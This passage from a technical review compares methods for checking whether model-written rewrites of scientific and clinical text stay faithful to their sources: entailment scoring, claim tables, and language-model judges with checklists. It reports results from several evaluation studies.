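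The two studies may disagree partly because they describe shifts of similar size differently. If Abdulhai and colleagues' largest shift for "minimal" edits with feedback, 0.312, were the full Euclidean distance between two embeddings of length 1, their cosine similarity would be 0.951, just above the level that Sourati and colleagues cite as a sign of retained content. This comparison is rough because the studies used different encoders and the shifts come from two-dimensional plots, which can understate distances.

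## Replacing the score: entailment checks, claim-by-claim checks and language-model judges

Because a similarity score measures only how close two texts are, researchers have proposed checks that test whether the source supports the rewrite. Software can run an entailment model on the two texts, check each claim in the rewrite separately, or ask a language model to judge the rewrite against written criteria. Unlike cosine similarity, all three can in principle tell a strengthened claim from a weakened one.

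### Running an entailment model from source to rewrite

An entailment model processes two texts together, a premise and a hypothesis. It estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (called "neutral"), and these add up to 1. To check a rewrite, software uses the source as the premise and each sentence of the rewrite as a hypothesis.

The order of the texts matters because a definite claim entails its hedged version but not the reverse. If a rewrite drops a "may", the correct label is therefore neutral, with the source as the premise.

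The software then combines the results for all the sentences. If *S* is the source, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the sentences of the rewrite and *p* is the probability of entailment, it can take the average probability or the share of sentences above 0.5:

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(S,h_i)\qquad \text{share supported}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}_{p(S,h_i)>0.5}$$

Averaging can hide an error here just as it does in BERTScore. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one false sentence scores 0.05, the average is 0.86. Using the lowest score would expose the false sentence, but then a single scoring mistake by the model is enough to reject a good rewrite.

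In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) applied both formulas to 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers, and a small entailment model compared every sentence with the trial's registry record. The average probability of entailment was between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on which model wrote the summary. One annotator also rated 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims received the lowest average rating, 1.55.

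The entailment average correlated at 0.30 with the annotator's combined rating, but at only −0.06 with the rating for unsupported claims. With 51 summaries, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second correlation is about −0.33 to 0.22, so the model may have had a weak ability to detect unsupported claims, but not a strong one.

Williams argues that a plausible addition can get a high entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. But a correct entailment model would label such a sentence neutral and give it a low score. The high scores may therefore come from this particular model or from the unusual premise, which is a structured record rather than ordinary prose. Summaries with higher contradiction scores also tended to get better ratings for balanced reporting, when they should have got worse ones, assuming a 3 means what the rating instructions say.

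Giving the summarising models related research abstracts raised the average entailment score by 0.0125, a small but statistically significant gain. Since the score didn't track unsupported claims, the gain isn't evidence that the summaries contained fewer of them.

A model that reads both texts together can still be influenced by shared wording. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) trained a small model to decide whether a document supports a claim. Its typical errors included mishandling negation and accepting claims because they shared words with the document. The entailment model in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* fell to about chance on texts from a separate author.

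### Stress tests on long documents

Many support metrics can't process a whole research paper at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used a common workaround. For each summary sentence *h*, cosine similarity selects the *K* closest passages *d*₁ to *d*_K in the source. The metric *M* scores the sentence against each passage, and the highest score counts:

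$$\text{score}(h)=\max_{1\le k\le K}M(h,d_k)$$

The summary's score is the average of its sentence scores. The metric uses cosine similarity only to find passages on the right topic, a task that suits it, but can't count a sentence as supported if the search misses the passage that supports it.

Mujahid and colleagues tested whether six metrics give stable scores when a summary's wording changes but its facts don't. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways, for example by paraphrasing it, shortening it or rephrasing its statements with negations that should cancel out. The table gives average scores for 100 answers to questions about computer science papers. SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv are versions of an entailment-based check, BARTScore estimates how likely a language model is to generate the summary from the source, and UniEval and MiniCheck are models trained to evaluate text.

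| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negated | Unrelated source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| AlignScore | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| MiniCheck | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| UniEval | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

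Paraphrasing hardly changed the average scores for these scientific texts. It had a much larger effect on summaries of court judgments, where AlignScore fell from 0.52 to 0.38. In the scientific set, the original answers averaged 0.32 or less on five of the six metrics, so a cutoff of 0.5 would probably reject most of them. Scores also depended on how much of the source was supplied. AlignScore rose from 0.15 to 0.27 when each retrieved sentence came with two neighbouring sentences on each side. Adding an unrelated sentence copied from the source raised five of the six scores.

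Mujahid and colleagues interpret the drops for negated summaries as a failure to recognise equivalent statements. But many of these edits probably did change the facts. In their published example, the original states that neural networks learn from observations of fluid flow. In the edited version, the networks "do not learn from observations", and a problem that was unsolved "remains solved".

An automatic check labelled 54 percent of sentences in the negated scientific summaries as contradicting the original summary, compared with less than 3 percent for each of the other edits. Mujahid and colleagues point out that such a check can misjudge a sentence out of context, and no human annotators verified the edits. The lower scores from UniEval and MiniCheck may therefore have been partly justified, and AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, whose scores appeared stable, may have missed real reversals.

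### A claim table for one rewrite

Splitting a rewrite into parts makes it easier to see what changed. Suppose a paper reports: "In 180 adults over 65 with chronic insomnia, a nightly dose of drug B appeared to shorten the time needed to fall asleep by about 12 minutes compared with placebo. Daytime drowsiness was more common with drug B." A model rewrites this as "A nightly dose of drug B helps older people fall asleep 12 minutes faster than a placebo does."

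| Element | Source | Rewrite | Supported by the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults over 65 with chronic insomnia | Older people | No, the group is wider |
| Intervention | Nightly dose of drug B | Nightly dose of drug B | Yes |
| Comparator | Placebo | Placebo | Yes |
| Outcome | Time needed to fall asleep | Time needed to fall asleep | Yes |
| Direction | Shorter | Shorter | Yes |
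| Size | About 12 minutes | 12 minutes | Debatable, because "about" is missing |
| Certainty | "Appeared to shorten" | "Helps" | No, the claim is more certain |

The table starts from the rewrite, so it can't reveal facts that the rewrite leaves out. Finding those requires a second pass that lists the facts in the source and looks for each one in the rewrite. Here, the second pass finds that the number of participants and the drowsiness are missing. A one-sentence summary can reasonably omit the 180 participants, but a patient choosing a sleeping pill would want to know about the drowsiness.

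The two passes give two separate figures:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{rewrite claims that the source supports}}{\text{all rewrite claims}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{source claims that the rewrite contains}}{\text{all source claims}}$$

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) applies this two-way design to the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. It checks facts from the model's conclusion against the review's abstract and plain-language summary, and facts from the reviewers' conclusion against the model's.

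Separate rows help because checkers can accept a compound claim when the evidence supports only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the checking model tended to do this when software had not split the claim. The sentence about drug B is a compound claim, and five of its seven elements are correct or nearly so.

Someone also has to decide which elements count and how much. *SciLens* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims against evidence such as tables, treats entities, values, directions and statistical qualifiers as central. It accepts a proposed mechanism without proof unless the evidence contradicts it. This is sensible when the evidence is a table of results, which rarely explains why an effect occurs. But the same rule would accept an invented mechanism in a rewrite unless the source contradicts it, and invented mechanisms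 are among the unsupported additions that worried Williams.

*Understanding before verifying* (2026), which checks whether papers cite their sources accurately, grades misreported values and contradictions as major errors. A claim that goes further than the cited paper without those faults is a minor error. Under that scheme, the widened population and lost hedge in the drug B example would probably be minor errors, even though they could lead a doctor to prescribe the drug to the wrong patients.

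### Scores built from separate claims

Software can automate this procedure by having a language model extract the claims and checking them one at a time. In the EURECOM paper *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (*Can We Trust the Judges?*), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues compared this approach with asking a language model for a single rating. They took 100 general-knowledge questions with long answers and made five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with about four-fifths of its selected facts changed. In one example, the first change was to the date of the US Declaration of Independence, and the worst version placed the colonies under Spanish rule.

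An ideal score would have a correlation near −1 with error severity. Six open-weight models acting as judges reached between −0.62 and −0.74. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit that splits both the answer and a correct reference into claims and then compares them, reached −0.87 with GPT-4o-mini. A cheaper version, in which an open-weight model split the texts and an entailment model compared the claims, reached −0.82 or −0.83.

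The comparison partly favours RAGAS because its model was not among the judges. But Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 when it only split the texts and the entailment model did the checking, so the procedure itself seems to help.

The test also suits a method that counts claims, because each step up in severity changes another group of facts. RAGAS's average score fell from about 1 to 0.2, closely matching the share of facts that remained. This shows that the method can measure how much of an answer is wrong, but not that it would detect a single "roughly" changed to "exactly" in a research abstract.

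Results on scientific text are less encouraging. In *POSTERSUM*, Saxena, Minervini and Keller (2025) had models write abstracts from images of machine-learning conference posters. They then scored four systems with SummaC and with FActScore, which splits a text into small facts and calculates the share that a reference supports. Both scores are out of 100.

| System | SummaC | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
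| Llama 3.2, trained on the posters | 21.55 | 76.67 |
| MiniCPM, prompted to work step by step | 23.03 | 92.10 |
| GPT-4o | 23.25 | 94.44 |
| Segment & Summarize, the researchers' own method | 25.41 | 94.67 |

The abstracts had very little support according to SummaC, while most or nearly all of their facts were supported according to FActScore. Saxena and colleagues conclude that both metrics fail on scientific text, but they had no human accuracy ratings to show how far off each metric was.

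The choice of reference text could explain some of the low SummaC scores. Both metrics compared the generated abstract with the published one, not with the poster, so an accurate detail that appeared only on the poster would count as unsupported. That would lower both scores, so it can't explain the high FActScores. Both metrics ranked the four systems in the same order, so their rankings may be more useful than their absolute values, though four systems are too few to establish this.

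Errors can also enter when software extracts the claims. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that writes papers and checks each sentence against a stored list of claims. Human raters audited five AI-written papers, some by this team and some by a single agent, and found only one wrong number among 618. Claims broader than the experiment were more common. One abstract stated that mislabelled data lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only logistic regression. The agent that checked sentences against the list missed this, but flagged it when it checked the finished paper without the list. Checking against the list can't catch a claim that is already too broad there, because any sentence that repeats it will match.

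### Looking for missing facts

Automatic checks are particularly weak at catching omissions because the rewrite contains no wrong words to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes written from consultation transcripts. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy in which they had removed, added or altered one fact. They then calculated the share of pairs in which a language-model judge gave the flawed copy a lower score, where 0.5 is chance.

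Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting missing ones. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers made the judges stricter or more lenient, but not usefully better at finding omissions.

Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note worked better. Fox and colleagues tried this both as a multistep pipeline and as one long prompt. The pipeline flagged 24.6 percent of the notes that had omissions and 2.7 percent of the complete ones. The single prompt flagged 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent, respectively, at about a tenth of the cost per note. That rises to about a third if the pipeline can reuse its list of facts for several notes on the same consultation.

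Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common omissions are. If 100 of 1,000 notes had a serious omission, the pipeline would correctly flag about 25 of them and wrongly flag about 24 complete notes. The single prompt would correctly flag about 37 and wrongly flag about 56, so both methods would miss most of the incomplete notes.

Both methods failed to detect an omission when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. In one case, the note omitted an examination finding from its proper place but still referred to it in the diagnosis. A scientific abstract can have the same problem if it omits a side effect from the results but mentions safety in its conclusion.

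Fox works at Composo, an AI evaluation company, and the study covers consultations rather than papers. But research summaries also leave out facts. In FactPICO, for example, GPT-4 omitted the comparator when it summarized a trial of diet advice. The second pass in the claim table is therefore worth doing.

### One planted change and four judges

A language-model judge receives the source, the rewrite and instructions, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. The instructions may contain a rubric, which describes what each rating means, or a list of points to check. Ha and colleagues tested such judges on medical conclusions and found that they matched the average ratings of human experts fairly well. Belem and colleagues used one to compare the certainty of paired texts.

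Kaliutau tested in November 2026 whether such judges notice a small change when the text around it changes too. The experiment used 80 passages and planted one change in each. Forty changed modality, as in "may persist" to "will persist", 29 changed frequency or quantity, as in "some streams" to "all streams", and 11 changed precision, as in "roughly" to "exactly". Each altered passage appeared in three conditions:

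- The judge saw the original passage with only the planted change.
- A language model, Gemma 4 31B, reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word.
- The judge saw the same reworded passage, but its instructions included a checklist of commitments: factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causality.

The checklist also required the judge to reject added or dropped claims and changes in certainty, even if the overall message stayed the same. Alongside each altered passage, the judge was given the original with a heading added, which it should accept, and a text that contradicted the original, which it should reject. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage. The totals vary because some calls produced no usable verdict.

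| Judge | Planted change only | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

To measure the effect of rewording, Kaliutau compared verdicts on the same passage and used only passages with a verdict in both conditions:

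$$\text{increase in false approvals}=\frac{n_{\text{reworded only}}-n_{\text{unreworded only}}}{n_{\text{pairs}}}$$

*n* with "reworded only" is the number of passages that the judge approved only after rewording, and *n* with "unreworded only" is the number it approved only before rewording. For DeepSeek, the increase was (42 − 0) / 70, or 60.0 percentage points. It was 35.1 points for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. The checklist then reduced false approvals by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM.

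No verdict changed in the opposite direction in any of these comparisons. GLM's increase, the smallest, came from 17 passages whose verdicts changed. If rewording had no effect, the chance of all 17 changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁷, or about 0.000015.

Only three of the eight comparisons met all of Kaliutau's preset criteria, mainly because 36 of the 960 calls failed. But all eight effects would keep their direction even if every missing verdict had counted against them.

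The judges have almost the opposite weakness to similarity scores. Embedding-based scores are most likely to miss a changed word when the rest of the text stays the same. Three of the four judges usually caught the change in that situation, perhaps because it was the only difference. They missed it more often when it was one difference among many.

A judge can also notice a change and still approve the passage. One source sentence was "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered version replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected the passage when this was the only change. When the passage was also reworded, DeepSeek approved it and described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the reworded passage and cited the change in frequency. The checklist therefore made clear that such a change counts, as well as directing the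 judge's attention to the word.

### What the checklist result leaves open

The 80 passages come from a public dataset of texts written by language models, not from research papers. They range from 47 to 262 words, and some concern everyday subjects, such as how well people understand zips and bicycles. One annotator selected the planted changes, so nobody measured how often other readers would agree that each one altered the meaning.

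The reworded passages may also contain unintended errors. A review of 24 of them found a possible additional change in meaning in 20. In one passage, the sentence after "always" gave an exception to it, which made the planted change ambiguous. A judge with the checklist may have rejected some passages because of these accidental changes and still been scored as correct. The increase in false approvals is harder to explain by accidental changes, because extra errors should make a passage less acceptable.

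Kaliutau didn't test whether the checklist makes judges reject good paraphrases, which is the most important gap for a user. The only acceptable texts in the experiment were originals with an added heading, which are much easier to approve than a faithful rewrite in new words. A judge that rejected every reworded passage would have had a perfect result. Even on these easy texts, GLM accepted 69 of 77 with the checklist and 74 of 78 without it, a small sign that the checklist makes it too strict.

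### Judges that blame the wrong words

To act on a judge's verdict, a reader needs to know where the error is. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could detect, locate and correct errors planted in 1,001 answers from the science forum r/AskScience. A language model planted a plausible error in each answer by negating a statement or replacing a term, and human annotators confirmed that the result was wrong. In one answer, "your DNA gets copied over incorrectly" became "your RNA gets copied over incorrectly".

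The best model at detecting errors, Gemma 3 27B, was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. GPT-4o was right 67 percent of the time when it saw one answer and 60 percent when it saw the correct and altered answers side by side. Gemma 3 12B, however, improved from 65 to 71 percent when it saw both answers.

When models failed to locate a replaced term, their guesses were usually far off. About 61 percent of 5,826 wrong guesses pointed to text unrelated to the error, often a prominent technical term or a general scientific phrase, and around 91 percent shared no characters with the real error. Larger models' wrong guesses were only slightly closer. Even when the error was already marked, GPT-4o restored the exact original term in only 28 percent of cases. Several models had a BERTScore above 0.85 despite making many wrong corrections, so the metric would have hidden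 the failure.

This test used older models and gave them no source text, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. A judge that can compare "RNA" in a rewrite with "DNA" in the source has an easier task. The result is still a reason to check the words a judge flags before correcting a rewrite, because a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation.

### Errors, costs and expert review

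The methods differ in what they catch and in how much work they leave for a person.

| Method | Errors it is best suited to | False rejections | Cost | What an expert still needs to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, source to rewrite | Contradictions; in principle also lost hedges and widened claims | Likely with a fixed cutoff, because good scientific summaries can score low | Low; a small model can run on one computer | Unsupported additions and all omissions |
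| Claim-by-claim check | Changed facts, and some omissions if it also runs from source to rewrite | More likely as the number of claims grows | High, with at least one check per claim | Whether the claims were split correctly and which omissions matter |
| Language-model judge with a checklist | Changes in certainty, frequency and precision | Unknown for faithful full paraphrases | Moderate, with one call per rewrite | Disputed verdicts, the stated reasons and omissions |

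Claim-by-claim checks can reject a good text simply because they give the checker many chances to make a mistake. If a checker wrongly rejects 3 percent of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, a faithful rewrite with ten claims has a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm:

$$1-0.97^{10}\approx 0.26$$

*Peerify* (2026) examined why checkers reject supported claims. It took claims directly from research manuscripts, so the correct verdict was always "supported". In a sample of 150 wrong verdicts from five checkers, 91.3 percent occurred because the checker was stricter than its instructions called for or because the search missed the supporting passage. Every search method tested found less than 55 percent of the relevant evidence in its top ten passages. Supplying the whole source avoids the search problem, which is easy for a short abstract.

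The number of calls grows quickly when claims are checked in both directions. For a rewrite with ten claims and a source with 15, a simple pipeline needs two calls to list the claims and 25 to check them, while a judge needs one. A laboratory with thousands of rewrites could run a judge with a checklist on all of them and build the full claim table only for results that affect treatment or safety. But it would then catch none of the judge's false approvals among the other rewrites unless it also built the table for a random sample of those that passed.

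Experts are needed partly because it is hard to define how important a missing detail is. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the seriousness of each missing clinical detail, the models' agreement beyond chance was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, agreement between two models was 0.66, although the pairs of models and the details they graded also differed. Writing such a rubric for research findings requires people who know which details affect a decision.

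Human reviewers also miss errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which studies factual errors in medical text, found that annotators on a first reading overlooked major and minor errors that later reviewers confirmed. A language-model judge flagged more possible errors for the reviewers but couldn't replace the first human reading. Reviewers sometimes still disagreed after seeing all the evidence, perhaps because the decision required knowledge or judgment that they didn't share.
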